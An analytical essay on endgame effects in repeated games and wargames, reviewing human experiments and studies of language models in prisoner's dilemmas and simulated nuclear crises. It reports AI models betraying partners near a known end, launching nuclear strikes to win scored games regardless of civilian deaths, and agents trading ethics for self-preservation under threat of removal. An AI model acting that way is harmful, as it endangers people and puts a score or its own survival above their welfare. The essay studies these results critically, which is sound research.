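It is hard to tell just by watching why cooperation collapses in the last round. Some players may have cooperated only for the sake of later rounds. Others may have been willing to continue but stopped because they expected their partner to stop. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2011) describes an experiment that separates the two motives.

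Their 180 subjects in Tilburg played in pairs, and after each round the game had a 60 percent chance of continuing. That was just too low to make cooperation worthwhile for two players who each knew the other to be selfish. One player moved first and the other replied. In the main version of the experiment, both chose in advance what to do if the round was the last and what to do if it was not. The second mover also chose separate replies to a partner who cooperated and one who defected. The computer then revealed whether the round was the last and carried out the matching choices. A second mover who planned to defect on a cooperating partner in the last round could not have been acting from pessimism about the partner, because that choice applied only if the partner had already cooperated.

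Overall, players chose to cooperate 48 percent of the time if the game was continuing and 15 percent of the time if it was ending. In 44 percent of their complete sets of answers, second movers chose to defect in every case. In another 33 percent, they chose to return cooperation while the game continued and defect in the last round, which Reuben and Suetens call reputation building. They chose to return cooperation in both cases in only 6 percent, and to cooperate whatever happened in about 5 percent.

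The drop of 33 percentage points came mostly from first movers who expected to be exploited (18.6 points) and from second movers who were going to exploit them (13.6 points). Second movers who would have returned cooperation but met a defector accounted for less than one point, so the first movers' pessimism was justified. Reputation building earned second movers an average payoff of 48.0 points, slightly less than the 48.1 they would have earned by always defecting.

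Each pair played only one game, lasting 2.7 rounds on average, so the subjects had little chance to learn from experience. They already distinguished between last and other rounds in round 1, before anything had happened between them.

Sincere cooperation seems more common when it costs little. Chakraborty (2023), in *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play five-round games in which payoffs shrank every round, to three quarters of the previous round's in one group and to one quarter in another. Cooperation fell from 41 percent in the first round to 12 percent in the last with the slower decline, and from 27 to 23 percent with the faster one. By the fifth round, defecting on a cooperating partner gained a student less than one Canadian cent in the faster game, against about 63 cents in the slower one. In the faster game, players cooperated in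 the fifth round 93 percent of the time if both they and their partner had cooperated in the fourth.

Chakraborty estimates that 40 to 49 percent of the students were selfish and that 36 to 45 percent valued joint cooperation for its own sake. The second group is far larger than the handful of sincere reciprocators in Tilburg, but in Tilburg defecting in the last round added 11 points to a payoff of 22. The two results fit together if many people have a modest preference for joint cooperation that a large enough gain from defecting outweighs.

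### Alliances, truces and battles in wargames

None of these experiments used a wargame, so how well their results apply to one depends on whether its players face the same payoffs. In a truce between two armies that both need rest, each does best by attacking while the other rests, next best if both rest, worse if both fight, and worst if it is attacked while resting. This is the same ranking as the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An agreement not to mine a strait or attack satellites has the same form if each side would like to break it alone but would dislike it if both did. An alliance in Diplomacy also has this form, because two players can gain together at the expense of the other five.

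Ordinary combat between two sides is different. If one side's gain is always an equal loss for the other, the game is zero-sum, and the players have no cooperation to unravel because they can't both do better by cooperating. A known last turn still matters, because each side can work backwards from it to plan against the other. In the bridge example, it helps Blue decide when to attack and Red decide when to bring up reserves.

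Scoring rules can determine whether players have a reason to cooperate. Combat Mission gives each side points for the enemy troops it destroys, so neither player gains from not fighting. If each side instead only lost points for its own casualties, both could gain by not fighting. A tacit truce would then be possible, though it would be tempting to break it on the last turn.

If a wargame does contain such an agreement, the experiments suggest that betrayals among newcomers should cluster in the last turn or two. A four-day wargame has about as many turns as the longer games that Embrey and colleagues ran, and most wargame players go through a given game only once. In the first mild eight-round game that the students played, 57 percent cooperated in round 1 and 26 percent in round 8. Cooperation is more likely to unravel all the way back to the opening among people who play the same format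 repeatedly, which fits Birsan's impression that Diplomacy tournaments with an early fixed end start more violently.

Several features of wargames could speed up or slow down the unraveling of cooperation. Players usually sit in teams, and John Kagel and Peter McGee (2016) found that teams of two, who talked before each choice, defected earlier than individuals and unraveled faster. The teams tried to defect one round before their opponents without allowing for opponents who were thinking the same way. Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth (2006) found that players learned more slowly, both to cooperate early and to defect late, when payoffs were partly random. An umpire's dice may have a similar effect. Unlike most of these laboratory subjects, wargame players can also talk to their allies and may have to work with them afterwards. That should help agreements hold, though it is unclear how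 much.

The length of a turn also affects cooperation. Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea (2012) found that players cooperated much more when they could respond to each other almost at once. If a ten-round game is cut into 100 rounds, each worth a tenth as much, the first player to defect gains 0.2 points instead of 2, while cooperating throughout still earns 20 points more than defecting throughout. A wargame with three-week turns instead gives whoever breaks the truce three weeks of advantage before anyone can respond.

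Secrecy has a similar effect to slow turns. Suppose one ally breaks an arms agreement and the other, which is playing grim trigger, needs three rounds to find out. Defecting from round 8 of 10 then earns 7 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 36 points, against 30 for keeping the agreement and 32 for breaking it only in round 10. Even breaking it in round 5 loses no points, since three rounds at 5 points and three at 1 add up to 18, the same as six rounds at 3. Agreements that are hard to check are therefore likely to fail well before the last turn.

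Some players will keep an agreement to the end because they take their role seriously. Kreps and colleagues considered players who get extra satisfaction from joint cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an extra value of more than 2 points makes it best to cooperate with a cooperating partner even in round 10. It is still best to defect on a defector, so each player has to trust the other to cooperate. In a real alliance, the extra value can also come from still having an ally after the horizon, which belongs to W in the formula for the value of a plan.

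Suppose an exercise stops after round 10, but the alliance it represents would have continued for ten more rounds. A player who betrays a loyal partner in round 10 scores 32, while one who stays loyal scores 30. If the game continues and the partner never forgives the betrayal, the betrayer earns only 1 point in each of the next ten rounds and finishes with 42. The player who stays loyal earns another 30 and finishes with 60.

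But if the partner also sees that round 10 is the last and plans to defect, loyalty earns 27 points in the exercise and betrayal earns 28. The alliance is broken either way, so each player gets 10 more points over the next ten rounds, and betrayal still leads, 38 to 37. Each player may then report, accurately, that the ally was unreliable and that it was right to strike. The real allies, whose alliance has no fixed last round, would learn the wrong lesson from both reports.

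## What language models do when told which round is last

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play these games too. Researchers can easily repeat a game many times, changing only what the players know about its length. Unlike most students in laboratory experiments, the models have almost certainly encountered the theory before, because their training text includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma. A model that defects near a known end may have worked out the incentives or may be repeating the textbook answer.

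### A standoff with and without a known end

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) put two agents run by the same model into a repeated standoff. In each period, both agents simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. Chupilkin told the agents how the four outcomes rank but gave them no numerical payoffs. The ranking is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting.

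The program stopped every game after ten periods. In the baseline version, Chupilkin told the agents only that the number of periods was unknown. In a second version, Chupilkin told them there were exactly ten, changing nothing else. Two others kept the length unknown, but one added a third agent and the other let the agents send public messages. Chupilkin ran each version 20 times with each of four models, for a total of 320 games.

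| Model | Wars in 20 games, length unknown | Wars in 20 games, length known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 19 | 20 |
| Gemini (Google) | 18 | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 15 | 20 |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0 | 20 |
| All four | 52 of 80 (65%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |

Sonnet accounts for 20 of the 28 additional wars. The other three models attacked so often in the baseline that they had little room to attack more often.

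When the agents knew the length, 60 of the 80 wars began in period 1 and only one in period 10. Chupilkin concludes that the known end mostly pulled conflict forward instead of producing last-moment betrayals. The conclusion is right about the last moment, but 51 baseline games also went to war in period 1, so knowing the length added only nine wars in that period. The other 19 additional wars came later, nearly all in periods 3 to 9. Sonnet played 20 of the games with a known end, so it may have kept the peace for a while in all of them while the other models attacked at once.

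Unlike the students in the experiments by Embrey and colleagues, Chupilkin's agents did not need practice. They started each game afresh and still went to war before the last period in 79 of 80 games.

### What the agents wrote

Each agent also returned a short private explanation of its choice. When the length was known, Gemini's explanation named backward induction and worked from period 10 to period 1. GPT-5's reached the same conclusion in one sentence. In the baseline, Sonnet's described attacking as giving up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes for a single best outcome." Chupilkin sorted the explanations by recurring phrases and found backward induction in 27 percent of them when the length was known, compared with about 1 percent in the baseline.

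These logs show that the stated length affected the models' answers, but they are weaker evidence of how it did so. The prompt lists the action before the reasoning, so a model that fills in the fields in that order explains its choice after making it. Chupilkin also warns against treating the logs as a view of what happens inside the model.

The backward induction in the logs assumes that payoffs from peaceful periods add up, which the prompt does not specify. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, players keep earning points after a defection, but here an attack ends the game. Suppose payoffs do add up, and each period an agent earns 5 for attacking alone, 3 for peace, 1 if both attack and 0 for being attacked without attacking. In period 9, both agents expect to attack each other in period 10. If the other does nothing in period 9, attacking earns 5 points, while waiting earns 3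 + 1 = 4. Attacking is therefore better, and the same argument carries back to period 1.

Now suppose the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0, which keeps the ranking. Attacking in period 9 earns 4 points, but waiting earns 3 + 2 = 5. Two agents who expect each other to wait can then keep the peace until period 10. So the ranking alone does not show that a known end must lead to immediate war, unless it covers only how the game finishes. Gemini and GPT-5 may have read it that way, or they may have given the standard answer to a game that differs slightly from the standard one.

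Another limit of the design is that one attack ends the game, so nobody can retaliate or repair a broken truce, as players in most wargames can. Allowing messages cut the share of games that ended in war from 65 to 42.5 percent when the length was unknown, but Chupilkin did not test messages together with a known end. Hiding the length also may not keep agents from guessing at an end. In the three-agent version, where the length was unknown, Sonnet described period 10 as a "natural focal point" for defecting together, and two of the wars began in that period.

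### Models that stay loyal and models that defect in round ten

Models did not generally unravel this way in a larger study. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. The results include 7,668 ten-round sequences from games about cooperation, among them four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts gave numerical payoffs, the total number of rounds and the current round number. They labeled the options with neutral letters such as J and F instead of words such as "attack."

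| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games until round 9 and in none in round 10. Affonso compares this to the reputation building that Kreps and colleagues described. Cooperating until the last round and then defecting is also the best plan against a partner who plays grim trigger, as in the ten-round game worked through earlier. GPT-5 Nano, which defected from the start in line with backward induction, would earn less than half as many points from the same partner.

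Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds, and most of its defections there were probably replies to an earlier defection. Affonso ran the nine most advanced models only against fixed strategies, once per opponent, and some of those strategies always defect. Over the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent defected. Its cooperation hardly changed between rounds 9 and 10, so the announced end seems to have made little difference.

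Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training led these models to value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their explanations mention fairness even in the last round. Affonso also acknowledges that the models might not apply backward induction. Chupilkin's results count somewhat against this second explanation, since Sonnet went from no wars to 20 when it knew the game's length. But Chupilkin does not give Sonnet's version number, and the two games differ in several ways. For example, Affonso's players could punish a defection in the next round, while Chupilkin's could not recover from an attack. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered.

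The final-round figures also combine results from ten games. In a few of them, such as one about sharing a limited resource, refusing to cooperate is not always the best move even in round 10, so a model that cooperates there may still have taken the end of the game into account.

### Reacting to the kind of ending

If a model works back from the last round, its play should depend on how many rounds remain. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested this with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which range from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. In each round, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group receives 1.6 in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4. A selfish player keeps everything in the last round and, by backward induction, in every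 earlier round.

In the human experiment that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. On average, the models' contributions rose slightly at every size.

Teo then gave the models different descriptions of the ending. In one, the game lasted ten rounds. In another, it had no fixed end and an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the second game, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its answers, even though that game lasts only 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds on average, half as long as the fixed one. The model responded to the kind of ending rather than the game's expected length. The smaller models did not respond to either.

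Finally, Teo added the sentence "This is the final round." The largest model still contributed its usual amount at all but one randomness setting. Teo explains this with level-k theory, which sorts players by how many steps they think ahead. A level-0 player chooses naively, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, and so on. On Teo's account, the model retrieves a level that suits the category of game and keeps to it, without reasoning from which round it is in.

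The final-round test is weaker than it sounds. The example prompt in Teo's appendix describes a ten-round task, lists the results of two rounds and then announces the final one. If the models received prompts like this, they had contradictory information about the game's length, and continuing as before was not unreasonable. The Qwen family tested is also old. Teo accepts that the larger models in Affonso's study do defect in the last round, and suggests that the ability to reason back from the end may appear only in models larger than the Qwen models tested.

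An earlier comparison had similar results. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's experiment on endings with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In some games the players knew the exact number of rounds. In others a random draw after each round decided whether to continue, with the odds set so that these games had the same average length as the fixed ones. If both players cooperated, each earned 65 points, and if both defected, each earned 35. If only one defected, the defector earned 100 and the cooperator 10.

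| Average length | People, random end | People, fixed end | Models, random end | Models, fixed end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 round | 9% | 10% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 rounds | 27% | 10% | 38% | 21% |
| 4 rounds | 38% | 21% | 38% | 24% |

Both people and models cooperated more when the end was random. The first row compares two descriptions of the same game, since a game that continues with probability zero always lasts one round. People cooperated at similar rates under both descriptions, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a chance of continuing. Almost all of the difference came from Claude 3.5, which rose from 37.5 to 100 percent, and Claude 3.7, which rose from 25 to 62.5 percent.

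The models also cooperated at the same rate however likely another round was. If d is that probability, two players using grim trigger earn 65/(1 − d) each on average by cooperating. A player who defects instead earns 100 once and 35 in every later round, or 100 + 35d/(1 − d) on average. Cooperating earns at least as much when d is at least 35/65, or about 54 percent. The two-round game, with d at 50 percent, falls just below this threshold, and the four-round game, with d at 75 percent, is well above it. People cooperated 27 percent of the time in the two-round game and 38 percent in the four-round game, while the models cooperated 38 percent of the time in both. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, likewise found that the benefit of repeated play did not depend on the continuation probability.

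Models do mention the horizon when they explain their moves. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) collected nearly 32,000 explanations from tournaments in which each round had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of being the last. They argue that this reasoning influenced the moves. But in one explanation, Gemini gave a 25 percent chance of stopping as a reason to maximize points in the short term. With the tournament's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger can sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least 50 percent, and here it was 75. Gemini had a better reason to defect, because its opponent had already defected twice.

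### Scoring models against an end they never saw

An experiment can also go wrong because the researchers lose track of what the models knew. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier study of seven models, which included a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages. The first release said that the game lasted between 7 and 15 rounds and that the players knew the maximum but not the actual length. It then compared the models' cooperation with the constant defection predicted for a game with a known last round. By that standard, the cooperative models were failing to reason strategically.

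In fact every game ran for 15 rounds, but the players saw only the number of the current round, so the prediction did not apply. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who thinks there is at least an even chance of another round can cooperate for purely selfish reasons. The corrected version therefore describes the high cooperation rate, between 89 and 95 percent of usable answers, without presenting it as a departure from the theory.

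A second error made cooperation appear to unravel more than it did. The researchers had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. Some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the program recorded each empty answer as a defection. This affected 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In the raw records, cooperation fell to 76 percent as the game went on. Among the usable answers, it was still 89.5 percent in rounds 11 to 15. A reader who expected cooperation to collapse near the end could easily have mistaken the missing answers for evidence that it had.

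### What the result depends on

Cooperation varies widely by developer and changes in no consistent direction between model generations, so a finding about one model is a poor guide to its successor. In Affonso's data, overall cooperation by OpenAI's small "Mini" models fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 percent for GPT-5 Mini. Cooperation by Google's "Flash" models rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent for Gemini 3.

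Model size also matters, but its effect is harder to isolate. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its four larger models about 70 percent. Some of that gap may come from the opponents, because the small models in Affonso's study also played each other, while the large ones faced only fixed strategies.

Models trained to reason at length before answering vary in how often they cooperate. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated at most 9 percent of the time in any version of the experiment, but Claude 3.7, which also used extended reasoning, cooperated 25 to 66 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more often, 37 percent of the time, across Affonso's ten games.

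Chupilkin did not test different wordings of the prompt, arguing that there is no natural population of prompts to sample from and that small changes may turn the game into a different one. But wording can have a large effect. In the one-round games in the table above, Claude 3.5's results differed by 62.5 points between two descriptions of the same game. The effect also varies by model. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, removing the story from the instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8 percent to about 65 percent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 percent.

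The form of the agents' messages can matter as much as the instructions. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) describes ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between DeepSeek-V3 agents with selfish personalities. In the final round, the agents cooperated at least 88 percent of the time when they exchanged numerical messages and 18 percent of the time when they wrote in ordinary language.

The best way to tell calculation from a remembered rule is to use a game in which defecting at the end can be a mistake. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026) tests several models on such a game, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. Players pay into a shared pool over ten rounds and risk losing what they have kept if the pool misses its target. One of the models skipped its last payment in 93 percent of cases, equally often whether or not the group still needed the money, which looks like a fixed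 habit. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly skipped the last payment only when the pool had already reached the target, which means it was keeping track of the total.

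## Why losing players gamble as a deadline nears

A known end gives the losing side a reason to gamble if the game counts only who won. A narrow defeat then scores the same as a catastrophe. On the last turn, the losing side has no time left to recover by ordinary play, but a risky move might win and cannot lower its score.

### When a bad bet is the best move

Suppose Blue is behind on the last turn. A steady move wins 5 percent of the time and otherwise ends in an ordinary defeat. A drastic move, such as a nuclear strike, wins 25 percent of the time and otherwise brings disaster. If the game gives 1 point for a win and 0 for anything else, the steady move earns 0.05 points on average and the drastic one 0.25, so Blue should choose the drastic one.

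Now suppose disaster is worse than ordinary defeat by c times the gap between victory and defeat. The drastic move is then worth 0.25 − 0.75c, which is more than 0.05 only if c is below about 0.27. This assumes that a victory won by a nuclear strike is worth as much as any other. If it is worth half as much, c has to be below 0.1.

The drastic move equals the steady one when its chance of winning is (0.05 + c)/(1 + c):

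| Extra cost of disaster, c | Chance of winning the drastic move needs |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.27 | 25% |
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 91% |

A game that scores a disaster the same as any other defeat puts its players in the first row. Most of the extra harm from a disaster comes after play stops, so it belongs to W in the formula for a plan's value.

A drastic move can be worth making for a losing player even if it gains nothing on average. Suppose Blue is 2 points behind and neither of its moves changes the margin on average, but the results of the steady move have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and those of the drastic move 3 points. If the results follow a normal distribution, Blue overtakes Red about 5 percent of the time with the steady move and 25 percent with the drastic one. If the drastic move also loses Blue half a point on average, Blue still wins about 20 percent of the time.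 A side that is 2 points ahead would cut its chance of winning from about 95 to 75 percent by making the drastic move, so it should make the steady one. If the game scored the margin instead of the winner, two moves with the same average result would be worth the same to both sides.

A losing player who knows when the game will end should usually wait before gambling. Suppose steady play has a 5 percent chance of winning on each turn, and a drastic move that stays available has a 25 percent chance. With two turns left, playing steadily first and gambling on the last turn if that fails wins 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25, or about 29 percent of the time. With three turns left, waiting until the last turn to gamble wins about 32 percent of the time. The losing side therefore looks restrained for most of the game.

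### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

The most detailed evidence on deadline gambles comes from games between language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 actions that Payne had described in words. Payne also gave the actions numbers, which the models did not see. The numbers ran from −95 for complete surrender, through 450 for a nuclear strike on a military target, to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers.

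The side that chose the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that got 5 points ahead won outright. Threats to destroy cities gained much less territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear combat wore down the forces of both sides, but the destruction of cities did not count towards the result, so c in the example was zero. The only exception was a rule that ended the game if both sides launched all-out nuclear war on the same turn, which never happened.

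Nine of the games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, which the models knew, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves, except in the averages.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
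| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0 percent in open-ended games to 75 percent in games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900, a level between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. It used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every deadline game. Claude behaved much the same in both kinds of game, but its record fell because its opponents, especially GPT-5.2, had become more dangerous.

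Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the limit. Payne counts 11 of the 12 as knockouts, so most of the late endings came from a decisive move rather than the clock running out.

The clearest deadline gamble came in a scenario about mining rights. The permits were due to expire after 15 turns, and the side with more territory would get them all. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on turn 15. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover," and that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." It launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

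Payne also gave the models eight ways to concede, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. Under these rules, a small concession was worth nothing to a side that was going to lose anyway. But that can't fully explain their choices, because the models made no concessions in open-ended games either.

### Why restraint misled the opponents

Each model could see what its opponent had announced and done over the previous five turns. Before the strike on turn 15, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had kept its word for five turns in a row, choosing major conventional operations each time, and predicted that it would do the same again. But each of those turns had another turn after it, so Claude could not tell from them what GPT-5.2 would do when it had no chance to recover later.

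In a 12-turn standoff, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points on turn 11 and was close to winning outright. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude wrote that "desperation may override those constraints," yet it predicted only a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won by a knockout. One turn remained, but GPT-5.2 had good reason to treat turn 11 as the last because Claude might have won the game then.

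Gemini made a similar mistake in a 20-turn scenario about a regime facing overthrow. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 made a nuclear threat but chose conventional operations. Gemini expected it to again do less than it had threatened. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes and Gemini lost.

Payne describes GPT-5.2 as having used its reputation for restraint as a weapon, but allows that this may not have been intentional. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced the same level of action as it chose, which suggests it was not trying to deceive its opponent, but the rules revealed announcements only after both sides had moved. A player waiting for a better moment to gamble would leave the same record as one laying a trap. In either case, the leader should consider what a losing opponent can still gain, as well as what it has done so far.

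Payne suspects that training explains GPT-5.2's restraint. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer cautious ones. On this account, GPT-5.2 is reluctant to escalate, but the prospect of certain defeat can overcome that reluctance. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this. But pure calculation doesn't explain GPT-5.2's behaviour in the open-ended games well. A knockout in those games was as final as a deadline, yet GPT-5.2 kept avoiding escalation while opponents pushed it towards a knockout.

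### How much of this was the deadline

Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the open-ended games, which were about alliances and rising powers. Two of the four deadline scenarios put the state's survival at stake, and their instructions came close to recommending nuclear weapons. Payne told the models in the first-strike scenario that hesitating meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action," and in the regime scenario that "all options must be considered." Either instruction could have raised escalation even without a deadline.

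The mining scenario is better evidence because it threatened economic decline rather than destruction. GPT-5.2 won both games there, with peaks between 450 and 725. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 stayed restrained. These rounds are close to the ideal comparison, but Payne gives no tally of them. Chupilkin changed only what the agents knew about the length of the game, though in a much simpler standoff.

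The sample is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random among its 12 games against other models, it would have lost all four open-ended games about 3 percent of the time. It also played Claude, the strongest player overall, in three of the four open-ended games, and Gemini, the weakest, in five of the eight deadline games. The difference in opponents can't explain the whole change, since GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games against Claude and won all three deadline games against it.

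Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but by accident. Whenever a model chose an action numbered 125 or higher, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. These accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games, and they raised GPT-5.2's choices of 950 in one case and 725 in the other to all-out war. Payne writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he correctly attributes both cases to accidents in the main text and other footnotes.

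A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only raise the level of violence. Both of GPT-5.2's accidental attacks ended the game at once, so neither side could react. The critic adds that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11 percent of its actions, while newspapers reported nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. Both figures can be right because a long game includes many actions, and a single nuclear one is enough for the game to count.

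The main finding holds despite the accidents. Even if both of those games had been defeats, GPT-5.2 would have won four of its eight deadline games, compared with none of the open-ended ones. But Payne's claim that all three cases of all-out war came as a deadline approached is too strong, because only the strike on turn 19 of 20 was close to the limit. Gemini's came on turn 4 of 15 and one of GPT-5.2's on turn 5 of 15, and the first-strike instructions better explain those two.

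### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun Payne's games with newer models or with only the deadline changed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) is the closest study. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state on the final round of a contest over a resource. The first nine rounds were fixed in advance, and the opponent had no nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed a win. Touchent asked each model 30 times in each of three positions, and the table shows five of the models' launch rates in English.

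| Model | Losing, 10% to 55% | Level, 30% each | Winning, 55% to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The other four models launched at least 79 percent of the time in every position. Opus 4.6 launched only when nothing else could win, as the theory of the deadline gamble predicts. GPT-5.2 had shown restraint in Payne's open-ended games, but here, where a strike did not lower its score, it launched even when it was about to win anyway.

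The launch in Touchent's test can't fail or provoke retaliation, so it is not a true gamble. The test measures whether a model will ignore everything outside the score, such as civilian deaths, which the instructions never mention. Every question concerned the last round, so the results cannot isolate the effect of a deadline. The answers also depended on language. Opus 4.6 launched in 43 percent of the losing cases when Touchent asked in Japanese.

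Models are far more cautious when there is no game to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on crisis questions with five choices each, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers. Adding sentences that put the state's survival at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike made GPT-5.2 choose nuclear threats or use 4.2 percentage points more often.

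That effect is small compared with the change in Payne's games, which makes it less likely that alarming language alone caused the change. But answering a single question with no deadline or winner is a very different task from playing a wargame. Jensen and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 gave the same answer all five times on only 47 percent of the crisis questions, another reason for caution about conclusions from a dozen games.

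Some evidence suggests that the finality of defeat matters more than being behind. *MemeEconomy* (2026) tests whether AI agents trade ethics for survival in a simulation where they must earn karma points. Across three models, raising the target alone changed the agents' behavior by an average of 9 percentage points. Adding a threat to remove agents that missed the target increased the effect to 29 points. Also telling agents that they had been losing for several rounds reduced it to 14. A losing record seems unlikely to calm an agent, so some of that drop may be noise.

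The players' goals may matter more than any of this. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wargame about a border crisis between nuclear powers. AI players that set their own goals found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

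League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they do not claim to know why their results differ from Payne's. They propose a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately. Running the games both with and without a deadline would also answer the question that Payne's design leaves open.

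### Leaders who have real deadlines

Games between language models cannot settle whether people gamble like this. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide evidence about the models, not about the people who fight wars. They suspect that models escalate partly because the strategic writing they were trained on favors victory over defeat, and they urge strategists to write more about how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is nuclear war. But human players have escalated too. In games run by CSIS, some human teams playing China used nuclear weapons when facing defeat.

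A leader can also have a real deadline. In March 1918, Germany attacked on the Western Front with troops freed by Russia's withdrawal from the war, hoping to win before American soldiers arrived in large numbers. The offensive took much ground, but Germany lost men it could not replace, and by autumn its government was asking for an armistice.

Political scientists call it gambling for resurrection when leaders prolong or widen a war because they expect to lose power if it ends in defeat. Suppose a leader will be overthrown and executed after any defeat. Disaster is then no worse for the leader than an ordinary defeat, so c is zero and the drastic move is worth 0.25 to the leader, against 0.05 without it. If c is 1 for the country, the same move is worth −0.5 to everyone else. The leader has a real reason to gamble, even outside a game, but the gamble is still a bad plan for the country.

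Whether a game should allow the gamble depends on its purpose. If the sponsor wants to know what a cornered Red leader might do, scoring only that leader's survival may give a good forecast. But a game used to plan for Blue has to include what happens to the country in the score, or the highest-scoring plan will be Blue's version of the same gamble.

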